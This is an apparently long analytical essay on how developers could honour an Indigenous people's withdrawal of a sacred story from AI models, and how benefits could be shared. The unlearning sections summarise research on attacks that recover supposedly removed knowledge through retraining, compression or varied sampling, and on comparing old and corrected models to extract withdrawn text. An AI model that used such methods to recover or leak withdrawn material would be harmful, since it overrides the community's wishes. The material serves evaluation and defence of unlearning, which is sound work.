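If the elder's people ask a developer to withdraw the winter story, the weakest response is to block it at the output. A separate program checks each answer against a list and stops any that match, but the model stays the same. Swiss AI, the research initiative behind the open Apertus models, has planned a filter of this kind for personal data. On the information page for one model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, it advises users to download the filter every six months, but the page does not yet provide one.

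The project's use policy, which a contributor quotes in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *Apertus*, describes the filter as a file of hash values. These work like the fingerprints a people could use to register restricted passages. Hash matching suits a phone number, which has one correct form, but would miss a story told in new words. A program that compared meanings would catch more, but the developer would have to keep a copy of the story to block it.

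A developer can also leave the story out of the training data for its next model. This helps only if that model is trained from scratch. Developers often save money by training an old model further on new data, and the new model then starts with whatever the old one learned from the story.

Unlearning goes further and changes the existing model so that it behaves as if the developer had never used the story. The most drastic remedy is to destroy the model. That would be fair if a company had built a speech recogniser mostly from one people's recordings without asking. Destroying a general model over a single story is hard to justify, because many other people, including other Indigenous communities, would lose a tool they use.

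### Exact and approximate unlearning

Chance affects training, for example through the order in which documents arrive. Training twice on the same data therefore gives two different models, and "the model as it would have been" is really a range of possible models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, built their definition on this. Call the withdrawn texts W and the rest of the training data D. Let A be the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

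Pr[U(A(D ∪ W), W) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S].

Training on all the data and then unlearning W must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without W from the start.

Approximate unlearning only has to come close. One common version requires that

Pr[U(A(D ∪ W), W) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D) ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can become more than about 1.1 times as likely as it should be. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. In practice, as Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, approximate methods for language models come without formal guarantees, and researchers judge them by testing the result.

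*Proof of Unlearning* (2022) distinguishes exact unlearning methods, which work on the training algorithm, from approximate ones, which work on the model's weights. To confirm exact unlearning, a community needs a record of how the developer trained the model. It can't confirm this by examining the weights, because different data can produce the same weights, and training again on the same data can produce different ones.

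The definition also depends on what the developer puts in W. If W contains the archive's page but D still contains the homework site's copy, the new model can still generate the story even if the developer fully satisfies the definition.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often a model can still complete passages after they are deleted from its training data and it is retrained. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Some passages survived in near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that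 any model could continue. When they also deleted text that shared shorter runs of words with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

A developer that honours a withdrawal should search for fragments and near-copies of the page the community names, as well as the page itself. The search is cheap, and skipping it could make an expensive retraining pointless.

### Sharded training

The obvious way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain the model without the withdrawn data. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would mean repeating about 47 days of work. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed sharded training to avoid most of this work. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. When someone withdraws a text, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

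The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can start from the last copy saved before the model trained on the withdrawn text.

If a data set is split into 20 shards of equal size, retraining one shard takes 5 per cent of the computation of a full run, ignoring the slices. If all of a community's texts are in one shard, withdrawing them takes that 5 per cent however many there are. If the developer scattered k texts across the shards at random, the expected share of a full run is 1 − (19/20)^k.

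| Texts withdrawn | All in one shard | Scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 40 | 5% | 87% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% |

Every copy of a text has to be removed, so withdrawing one story that appears on ten websites takes as much retraining as withdrawing ten stories. A developer can reduce the retraining if it knows beforehand which texts belong together. Bourtoule and colleagues modelled a company that expects more deletion requests from some countries than others and arranges its data to match. A developer could similarly put all Indigenous material that carries conditions into one shard, a portion of the data used to train a separate model, if its provenance records were good enough to find that material. But if 20 such models decided by simple majority vote, the 19 trained without a language would usually outvote the one trained on it.

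The method worked well on easy problems. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss considerably.

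The time saved by sharding also disappears once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) adds that simultaneous requests in several shards make retraining slow and resource-intensive. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that exact systems require changes to the original training process. Developers therefore have to plan for sharding from the start, and can't use it to remove data from a model already trained in the usual way.

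### Can removed material come back?

Approximate methods edit the finished weights instead. One, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the withdrawn text, so each adjustment makes the correct next word less likely. Another scrambles the internal signals that a topic produces so that later layers can't use them. Developers usually combine these edits with ordinary training on other text to limit the damage to the rest of what the model has learned.

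An edited model may stop reproducing the story but still retain it, so researchers test these methods by trying to recover the removed material. Sometimes querying the model differently is enough to recover it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes tests that sample varied answers instead of taking the most likely one, or that repeat key words from the question. Neither kind of test requires access to the model's weights.

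Retraining is usually more effective at recovering withdrawn knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that attacks that changed the weights often restored accuracy to near the original model's level. Further training on a small number of withdrawn or closely related examples fully restored the knowledge, but training on unrelated examples did not.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar attack on four models. On one, Zephyr-7B-β, two methods had reduced accuracy on the removed material almost to the level of guessing, and retraining raised it again by 28 and 27 percentage points. Accuracy recovered most with the methods that had looked best before the attack.

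The same model also regained about 17 points when it was retrained after gradient ascent, but this figure is misleading. Unlearning had damaged the model so badly that retraining mostly repaired its ability to answer questions at all, raising its general accuracy from 26 to 55 per cent. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts a gain as recovery only if the model doesn't improve by a similar amount on matched control questions.

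Compression can also bring material back unintentionally. It stores weights at lower precision so that a model can run on cheaper machines. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the rounding step, rounding can undo the change. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method after compression to 4 bits per weight. On news articles, the score for word-for-word recall rose from 1.1 to 5.8, and the score for knowledge of the content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose on books. The knowledge score matters more for a restricted story, because the people's rule covers telling the story, not just reciting one translation of it.

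The best recent result comes from *RepSelect* (2026), which removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. Neither compression nor retraining on 282 documents of ordinary biology or unrelated text raised the probability of correct answers by more than 0.1 points. Retraining on text closer to the removed material was still the most effective attack. Removal by a good method may last through ordinary use, but biology exam questions differ greatly from a story, so the result may not carry over.

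The main worry is probably that a company would tune an edited model on regional folklore and accidentally restore the winter story. A determined attacker is less likely to do this, because someone with enough of the story to retrain a model on it hardly needs the model.

*FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that a rapid stream of unlearning requests can degrade a model far beyond the loss of the targeted data. If hundreds of communities withdraw material, the developer should process the requests in batches and check after each batch that the model hasn't become worse in the languages of communities that chose to leave their data in.

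### Designs that allow for withdrawal

#### FlexOlmo's removable modules

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps each owner's data in a separate part of the model. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which a router selects which of several parallel sub-networks, called experts, process each token.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model on a trillion tokens. Each data owner freezes a copy of that model and adds a new expert beside the frozen one. The owner trains the new expert on its own data and machines, so the expert learns to work with the public part. The owner also makes a router entry, which starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. The developer combines the experts and entries without seeing anyone's data. To withdraw an owner's data, the developer removes that owner's expert and router entry.

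In the experiment, data sets that the team assembled itself, such as news, Reddit posts and academic papers, stood in for those of real owners. Shi and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this separation on a smaller version, using public web text, mathematics, educational text and code.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| Ordinary mixture, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 |
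| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture, twice the computing power, all the data | 51.5 |

The model that kept the data separable scored 3.7 points lower than the best comparison model, but no lower than a model with the same computing budget. Removing the news expert from the full version made it worse at news writing but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

The guarantee may not fully hold for the version that scored 47.8. That version includes an optional step that tunes all the router entries together on public documents resembling each owner's data, so some trace of an owner who has withdrawn could remain in the other entries. A strict withdrawal would mean repeating that step or omitting it. The version without it scored 46.7.

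Dataset size is a bigger obstacle for communities. Each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens. Te Hiku's 5,000 hours of speech, estimated earlier at 90 million tokens, would be less than 0.2 per cent of that. Several peoples could share an expert, but if one withdrew, either everyone's material would be removed or the others would have to train a new expert.

An expert can also reveal the data its owner trained it on. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and tried ten times to get each continuation. The mathematics expert alone closely reproduced 1.6 per cent of the continuations, compared with 0.7 per cent for the combined model and 0.1 per cent for a model that had never trained on the documents. A people with sacred stories might reasonably find even 0.7 per cent too high. Shi and colleagues recommend adding formal privacy protection for sensitive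 data.

#### Apertus and old crawls

The Swiss universities that developed Apertus applied websites' current opt-outs to data collected in earlier years. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, selected the million English-language websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If it blocked AI crawlers, they deleted the site's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

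Applying a website's later opt-out to older crawls has a modest drawback, and it answers the common complaint that no one can control an old crawl. If the university archive had blocked AI crawlers in 2024, Apertus would have left out copies of the archive's page that a crawler took years earlier.

However, when the project has no robots.txt file for a site, it treats the site's data as usable. A small community website could easily fall outside the top million, and its current refusal would then not remove its old pages. The old pages of an archive that took its whole site offline would also remain, even though closing a site is a much clearer refusal than editing a file. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) also points out that many rights holders have no control over the robots.txt file.

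Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that although they apply new opt-outs to old crawls as well, they continued training from the first version's finished weights instead of starting with fresh ones. If a site opted out between the two versions, the new data exclude it, but the new model can retain what the first version learned from it.

Images are harder to filter. In one large collection of web pages with images, removing only the sites known to refuse would discard about 2 per cent. Keeping only sites in the project's robots.txt records would discard about 96 per cent, because the project had no record for most of the collection. Xu and colleagues report that they cannot apply site opt-outs to some other image data sets because these don't preserve the original page's address.

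Apertus is also less likely to recite its training data, because its developers leave out a random subset of tokens when they score the model's predictions during training. The model is therefore never trained to predict a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data. The method helps prevent a model from copying a translation, but the model can still learn the story's plot.

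#### A searchable store outside the weights

A developer can also keep restricted texts out of training and put them in a database instead. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Companies already use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, to let chatbots answer from the companies' own documents.

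The developer can then withdraw the story simply by deleting it from the database, its search index and its backups, so later searches can't find it. If the story may be told only in winter, the database could release it then and withhold it for the rest of the year, which removable modules and site opt-outs can't easily do.

But looking up passages doesn't teach a model a language. A store could supply a Lakota text, but a model that had learned no Lakota would handle it badly, so communities that want fluent tools must still decide what may go into the weights. The developer must also keep records of conversations out of later training, or the story could enter the weights through the answers that quoted it.

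### A sacred story with many copies

Suppose the winter story is a sacred narrative, and both the archive and the elder's people want it withdrawn. By this time, a homework site has quoted it, a blogger has translated it into Spanish, and a company has used a language model to write a thousand children's stories, some based on the winter story. Another developer has trained a smaller model on the first model's answers.

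| Where the story survives | Removing a FlexOlmo module | Apertus opt-out by the archive | Deleting from a searchable store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive's page | Gone, if only that module used it | Gone from the next data set | Gone from later answers |
| Quotation elsewhere | Remains in the public part or another module | Remains unless that site opts out too | A wording search can find it in the store |
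| Spanish translation | Remains in the public part or another module | Remains unless that site opts out too | A search by meaning may find it |
| Synthetic stories | Remain wherever a developer used them | Usually have no link to the archive | A search may find close retellings |
| Model trained on another model's answers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Withdrawal works best with the database, because people can search it and delete what they find. But if the underlying model learned the story from the homework site, it could still reproduce the story after the database copy was deleted. A developer would therefore also need to screen the training data, and someone who knows the story would have to review likely matches.

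The last two rows are the most difficult, because material that one model writes for another may carry no sign of its origin. Xu and colleagues found that Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less common languages. They checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that named another provider as its maker. They suspect that the model picked up the trait from text written by other models, and they cite research showing that models can transmit behaviour through data that contain no visible trace of it. This suggests that developers can't rule out that a model has inherited something just by searching its training data for the obvious words, though it doesn't prove that a whole story can be passed on in the same way as a wrong name.

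### Why released weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy. The developer can remove the file from its page and ask people to update, but it can't change or delete the copies they already have. Some people will already have compressed the model, combined it with another or trained it further. Even a perfect unlearning method for Whisper would remove the data's influence only for users who chose to install the corrected version.

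Users must accept a use policy before downloading Apertus 1.5, which gives the developers a way to notify them of changes. But the licence allows redistribution, and the forum contributor who quoted the policy argued that people who receive the model from someone else need to follow only the licence. Any duty to use the filter may therefore not apply to them.

Publishing a corrected model can make withdrawn data easier to extract for anyone who also has access to the old one. Wu and colleagues trained models on test documents, then used exact unlearning to create versions with some of those documents removed. They gave an attacker the first half of each removed document and measured how often the attacker could reproduce the rest exactly. With Llama2-7B and a set of news and book texts, the attacker succeeded in 1.3 per cent of cases using the corrected model alone, 38.4 per cent using the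 old model alone, and 43.8 per cent by comparing the two models' predictions. With the smaller Phi-1.5, the comparison raised the success rate from the old model's 10.1 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

These models had trained on the documents repeatedly, so a story that appeared once in a web crawl would be much harder to extract. The result still gives developers a good reason not to release a corrected model with a list of exactly what they removed. They can send the details privately to the people who asked.

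### Orders to destroy models

The nearest legal precedent for withdrawal is a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The order required Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived even partly from them. The company was already bankrupt, so the order mattered mainly as an example.

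In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the photo company Everalbum agreed to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC had alleged that the company kept those photos and misled users about face recognition. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms it had built on data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, included a similar deletion requirement.

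The principle behind these orders, that a company should not keep what it built from data it had no right to, would serve Indigenous communities well. But the cases concerned consumers and children as individuals, and the FTC decides which companies to pursue. A people can't obtain such an order simply by showing that a developer ignored its collective right. The models also served narrow purposes and depended heavily on the disputed data, whereas one story has a tiny influence on a foundation model.

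The FTC's case against Everalbum would apply much more closely if a company told a nation that it would not train on the nation's recordings and then did so. The FTC could treat that broken promise as deception, as it did with Everalbum. Communities in the United States therefore have a good reason to get a developer's promises in writing and in public.

### What a developer could promise today

A developer that keeps its models on its own servers could promise to block known wordings of a story and delete it from any searchable store within days. It could remove the text and its near-copies from its training data, and check later data sets against the people's list. It could also promise to leave the material out of the next model it trains from scratch, and set a date for retiring every model trained on it, because the current model could otherwise stay in use for another five years.

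When an Indigenous people asks a developer to withdraw a story from a trained model, the developer can try approximate unlearning and let the people's own reviewers test the result, including after compression and further training. It should describe the outcome as making the story less likely to appear, and should not promise that the current model no longer retains it. The developer can promise exact removal only for material that it kept in a separate shard or module from the beginning, and only for the copies it has found.

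A developer that publishes a model's weights can promise to leave a community's story out of future releases, but not to withdraw it from past ones. The developer should tell the community this before it agrees to let the story be used for training.

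## Sharing the benefits of trained models

A developer that can't remove a community's material from a released model can still pay the community for having used it. Communities that agree to training may also want something in return. Hudson and colleagues describe a right to benefit that extends from data to "derivatives of data", which plausibly include a model trained on a people's recordings.

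### Forms of benefit

Under the CARE principles, a benefit should reach an Indigenous people as a group and serve aims they chose. Some common offers meet this standard much more easily than others.

| Form of benefit | Does it meet the CARE demand for collective benefit? |
|---|---|
| One-off payment | Yes, if it is fair and goes to a body the people chose |
| Royalties | Yes, on the same conditions, once there is income to share |
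| Free access to a general product | Not if everyone else gets the same access |
| Tools in the language | Yes, if speakers wanted them and tested them |
| Computing power | Yes, if the community has the data and staff to use it |
| Training | Yes, if trainees can work on their own people's projects |
| Jobs | Only partly, because the wages go to individuals |
| Joint ownership | Yes, and it can also give the people a say in later decisions |

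Paying a speaker for her time is fair, but it doesn't share the benefits of the trained model with her people. The University of Waikato paid Ngaringi Katipa to record the Waikato voice. Her iwi will benefit if they get a voice they want and can control.

The value of a royalty depends heavily on whether it is a percentage of revenue or of profit. A company that spends all its income on chips has no profit to share, so a community should ask for a percentage of revenue and the right to inspect the accounts. A small community that urgently needs teachers might still prefer a fixed sum now.

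### Measuring what a language contributed

Suppose a developer sets aside $1 billion for everyone whose text it trained on and divides the money by number of tokens. If 100 million of the 15 trillion training tokens were in one language, that language's share would be about $6,700 (100 million ÷ 15 trillion × $1 billion), even though nearly all of the model's ability in the language may depend on those tokens.

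Payment by share of training tokens is based on volume, so the thousandth copy of a sports report earns as much per token as the only recorded grammar of a language. The obvious alternative is to pay according to how much difference each text made to the model, but the methods for calculating this give different results.

In an invented example, two archives each hold 50 million tokens in the same language, and their contents largely overlap. A model trained on the rest of the web is worth $990 million. Adding either archive teaches it the language and raises its value to $1 billion, but adding the other as well makes no further difference. Without the rest of the web, the two archives are too small to train a useful model, so they are worth nothing as training data.

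If the developer removes only one archive, the model loses no value because the other archive is still there. A rule that pays for the loss caused by each removal would therefore pay both archives nothing, even though removing both at once would reduce the model's value by $10 million.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging. Imagine the contributors joining in every possible order, and record how much value each one adds when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of those amounts. For contributor i among n contributors, the formula is

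φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over every group that leaves out i, |S| is the number of contributors in the group, and v is the value of a model trained on that group's data. The shares always add up to the full value of the model, and contributors that make the same difference to every group get the same share.

The three contributors in the example can arrive in six orders. The first archive adds $10 million only when it arrives after the web text and before the second archive, which happens in one order out of six. Its share is therefore one-sixth of $10 million, or about $1.67 million, and the second archive's share is the same.

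| Method | Each archive | Both archives |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | $3,333 | $6,667 |
| Removing one archive at a time | $0 | $0 |
| Removing both together | Not defined | $10 million |
| Shapley value, archives counted separately | $1.67 million | $3.33 million |
| Shapley value, archives counted as one | Not defined | $5 million |

The last two rows matter most for a collective right. If the archives count as one contributor, they arrive after the web text in half the orders, so their share is $5 million instead of $3.33 million. A people that negotiates as a whole can therefore receive more for the same recordings than its archives would separately, but the mathematics can't determine who counts as one contributor.

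#### The cost of an answer

An exact Shapley value requires a model for every possible combination of contributors. Three contributors have eight combinations, including the empty one, 20 have more than a million, and 500 communities would have about 3 followed by 150 zeros. Developers can instead estimate the value by sampling random orders in which to add contributors' data, but 1,000 orders of 500 communities would still take up to half a million training runs.

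Four combinations in the example include the web text. If each run cost $2.3 million, the earlier estimate for the larger Olmo 3 model, those four would cost $9.2 million. That is almost as much as the language ability is worth. Small test models would be far cheaper, but they could lead to undervaluing the archive, because a small model may learn little of a rare language from text that a large one can use well.

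Influence estimates avoid retraining. They use the finished model to estimate how much its answer to a test question would improve if one training document had counted slightly more. A standard version is

influence ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here L is the model's error, q is the test question and z is the training document. Each ∇L lists how the error would change with a small change in each weight, and H describes how those effects interact. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Computing ∇L for every document takes about as much computation as training on the whole collection once more, unless researchers first narrow down which documents to check.

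An influence estimate describes the effect of a small change near the finished model, so it can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a whole language. It also depends on the test questions, so an archive in a small language will look vital in a test written in that language and irrelevant in one written in English.

All of these methods measure the developer's gain. The elder's winter story would add almost nothing to a general model, so its price under any of them would be close to zero, although her people might consider its use a serious wrong. A community could use influence estimates to argue that its recordings matter to a product, but the estimates shouldn't be used to set the price. For new recordings, a negotiated fee plus a share of revenue from tools built for the language would be easier and cheaper to check.

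### The Cali Fund

Governments have already designed a levy that does not require measuring contributions. It covers digital sequence information, mostly genetic code from plants, animals and microbes that researchers store in public databases. A drug company can download a sequence without visiting the place the organism came from, much as an AI developer can download a story without meeting the people who tell it.

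The levy and its fund come from *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a decision by the members of the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. Under this decision, large companies in sectors that benefit from the data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue each year. A company counts as large if its three-year averages pass two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Companies don't need to work out which sequence led to which product. Those that use the data neither directly nor indirectly are exempt, as are public databases and universities.

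The listed sectors include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to sequence data. The scheme could therefore cover a company that sells a model trained on genomes, but it would not cover a chatbot company merely for training on Indigenous stories.

At least half of the money should, where appropriate and subject to national law, support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. The money may go through governments or directly to institutions that the communities choose. Direct payment is important because a government in a land dispute with a people is poorly placed to manage that people's money. Chauhan notes in *More biodiversity funding is reaching Indigenous communities* that nearly 39 per cent of new biodiversity money from the Global Environment Facility, an older international fund, goes to projects led by Indigenous and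 local communities, but that these communities are still fighting for control over how it is spent.

#### Receipts by late 2026

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Mongabay's *Indigenous leaders optimistic after resumed U.N. biodiversity conference in Rome* (2025) cites an estimate that it would raise $1 billion a year, and calculates that Moderna would have owed $30 million on $30 billion of Covid vaccine sales. The fund received its first payment, of $1,000, that November. A British government press release called it a "major milestone", according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. UNDP's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows that the fund held $997 at the end of the year, after earning $7 in interest and paying $10 in fees.

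By 20 October 2026, the UN biodiversity fund had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Prozomix had paid $5,000, E-BIOM $1,085 and TierraViva AI $1,000, and two other companies had pledged another $3,571. The half of the money received that is intended for Indigenous peoples and local communities would be about $3,500 worldwide.

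The main reason is that nobody has to pay. Industry lobbyists wanted the text to say that companies "may" contribute, and Mongabay treats the stronger word "should" as a gain, but the wording has made little practical difference so far. Juliette Landry of the research institute IDDRI told AFP, which wrote the Straits Times article, that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Another policy adviser said that no country had, or was even discussing, a law to encourage contributions. Companies also want safeguards on spending and assurance that they won't have to pay again under national rules. The drug industry's federation argues that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

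Governments returned to the fund at their October 2026 summit in Armenia. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on their total revenue or could choose to count only the products that use sequence data. The levy would lose its main advantage under the second option because somebody would have to establish which products used the data, though this option sounds fairer to companies that rarely use it.

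The summit president's draft decision, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the rates and calls for a study of payment by product. It would allow early payouts only once the fund reaches $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received by 20 October. Of the half for Indigenous peoples and local communities, 90 per cent would go to those in developing countries and countries in economic transition, and 10 per cent to those in developed countries. Māori, Saami, First Nations and Native American peoples would therefore share 5 per cent of the fund with other communities in developed countries. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts but describes the fund as still nearly empty.

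#### A similar levy on AI companies

A compulsory levy on AI companies could work without provenance records, which is a large advantage because those records are so poor. But at the Cali rates it would raise modest sums. If AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million. Half of that, divided equally among the 5,000 Indigenous cultures in the United Nations estimate, would be $10,000 each. A rate of 1 per cent would provide $100,000 each, enough to pay one or two language workers in many places.

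The levy would also need its own formula for dividing the money. The Cali draft relies mainly on a country's biodiversity, which has little to do with how much of a people's knowledge is in a web crawl. Giving each people an equal share, plus more for those in greater need, would be crude but much cheaper than measuring how much each people's data influenced a model.

A company that pays into the Cali Fund is entitled to a certificate stating that it has shared its monetary benefits fairly for that year. An AI company could present a similar certificate as proof that it had met its obligations to Indigenous peoples, including those that had refused it permission to use their data. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, similarly warned that the mechanism must not become another route for extraction without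 prior informed consent. Any certificate for AI companies should say plainly that payment does not give them permission to use the data.

### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

The largest payment for training material so far came from a copyright case in which several authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for copying their books. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but did not have to destroy its models.

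A book qualified for payment only if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries and it had an ISBN or an Amazon identifier (ASIN). Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The money goes to the copyright owners, usually authors and publishers.

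The elder's story fails nearly all of these tests. It has no book number or registration, and the developer copied it from a public web page. Even if the linguist had published it in a registered collection, the $3,000 would have gone to the linguist's heirs and the publisher. The elder's people would have received nothing because the law does not recognise them as owners of the story. A tribe that printed its own dictionary would hold the copyright but receive nothing if it had never registered the book in Washington. An Indigenous novelist with a registered book could rightly claim for her own work, like any other author, but this would not help communities whose knowledge is held collectively.

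The settlement shows that developers can pay for training data without accurately measuring its influence on a model. The payment was the same for every eligible book, however much the models had learned from it. In the token-share example, a book of 100,000 English words would earn about $9. Authors got over 300 times as much because Anthropic risked much larger damages at trial. Indigenous peoples generally have no comparable legal claim.

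### Deals between AI companies and Indigenous bodies

Published agreements with Indigenous peoples mostly provide money for projects, technical help or a role in a particular product. None appears to give them a share of the revenue from a general-purpose model. News companies have done much better. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp owned its articles, could sue over them, and had new ones to offer every day.

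Google's grant for the Waikato voice, titled "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies" (AcademicJobs, *University of Waikato Leads Māori-Led Sovereign AI with Dialect Voice Innovation*), is among the better offers. Because the money came without conditions, Te Taka Keegan was free to withhold the finished voice, even from Google. But Google gave the grant to the university, not the iwi. Because the grant was a gift, Māori have no right to another next year, and it does not compensate them for any Māori text Google has already used.

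The Māori Language Commission became guardian of the word list behind Google Maps' Māori voice under an agreement that has no public terms for sharing revenue. The commission is a state body, so its consent cannot replace that of the iwi whose place names the voice pronounces.

In February 2025 Meta announced a language programme with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Meta asked partners for recordings with transcripts, written text and translated sentences, and offered them workshops on building language tools with its open models. The government of Nunavut, in northern Canada, agreed to take part with Inuit languages. Such workshops can meet the CARE demand if Inuit staff go on to build what their communities want. However, Nunavut's government represents all the territory's residents, not only its Inuit majority, so it is not the same as an Inuit organisation. Meta also planned to release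 the resulting models openly, which would leave Inuit no practical way to withdraw them.

Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council suggest that communities ask whether companies pay adequately for the work of creating data, and how they share the benefits. Communities should also ask for permission to publish the answers. If every price is secret, a small nation has to negotiate without knowing what others received, while the company knows what it has paid.

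### Objections to payment

#### Sacred knowledge as a commodity

People whose own law treats knowledge as something to guard rather than own have good reason to worry about a market in it, because some things lose their meaning when people trade them. If a company offers $50,000 for a ceremony and the people refuse, its managers may assume they want $100,000. Once one family sells a song, other families may feel foolish for guarding theirs.

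This is a sound argument for not selling some material at all, and a people should be able to withhold it before any discussion of money. It is a weaker argument against all payment. Indigenous people sell books, art and language lessons without selling their ceremonies, and Hudson and colleagues include commercial use on a people's own terms among the rights they describe. A contract can also provide payment for work instead of knowledge. A nation might charge for the time an elder spends checking translations and license only ordinary conversation.

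#### Buying consent from poor communities

Consent must be free, but a community that cannot afford to repair its school may find it very hard to refuse a large offer from a company. The company could then cite a signature from the proper authority as evidence of consent, even though the people would have refused if they had another way to pay for the repairs.

A rule against paying poor communities for their recordings would leave them worse off, because companies would get the same recordings for less and the communities would still lack necessities such as a sound school roof. It would also be patronising to assume that poor people can't judge an offer. A better response is to make it easier for them to refuse. Companies should pay for the community's review whatever the answer, and should never make basic services part of the deal. Short licences also help, because a community that accepted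 poor terms in a bad year can refuse to let the company train another model on its recordings when the licence ends.

A compulsory levy would help because communities would receive money whether or not they licensed anything. This is a better reason to support a levy than the amount it would raise at the Cali Fund's rates.

#### A free tool as benefit enough

For a small language, a good free translator could easily be worth more to its speakers than $6,700. A company that builds one may never recover the cost from so few customers. If a people asks for such a tool and prefers it to payment, outsiders have no reason to object.

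The case for a free tool depends on its quality. Pine and the First Peoples' Cultural Council say that, to their knowledge, almost no AI technology can yet reach English-level quality in any Indigenous language, and that companies may demonstrate their tools in English without saying so. They cite US emergency services that sent unintelligible information in Alaska Native languages, which people believe an AI had translated. They also describe vocabulary books sold online with false content and invented authors. Such errors do more harm to a language with few fluent speakers, because fewer people can correct them. Exaggerated promises can also draw funding away from the community teaching that keeps a language in use.

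A company can withdraw a free tool or start charging for it, yet keep what it learned from the data. Under the Cali decision, training and technical help are "complementary" to payment, so a large company should provide both. AI developers should follow the same rule unless the Indigenous people whose data they use choose a tool instead of money. The agreement should then specify who tests the tool, how long the company must maintain it, and what the people receive if the tool is shut down.

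## What laws and treaties require

The law usually does not require developers to get an Indigenous people's collective consent before training AI on its stories. Governments owe Indigenous peoples duties that private companies mostly do not, and copyright protects authors rather than whole peoples. A people can still stop training or set conditions on it in some situations, which vary considerably between countries.

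### The UN Declaration in Canadian law

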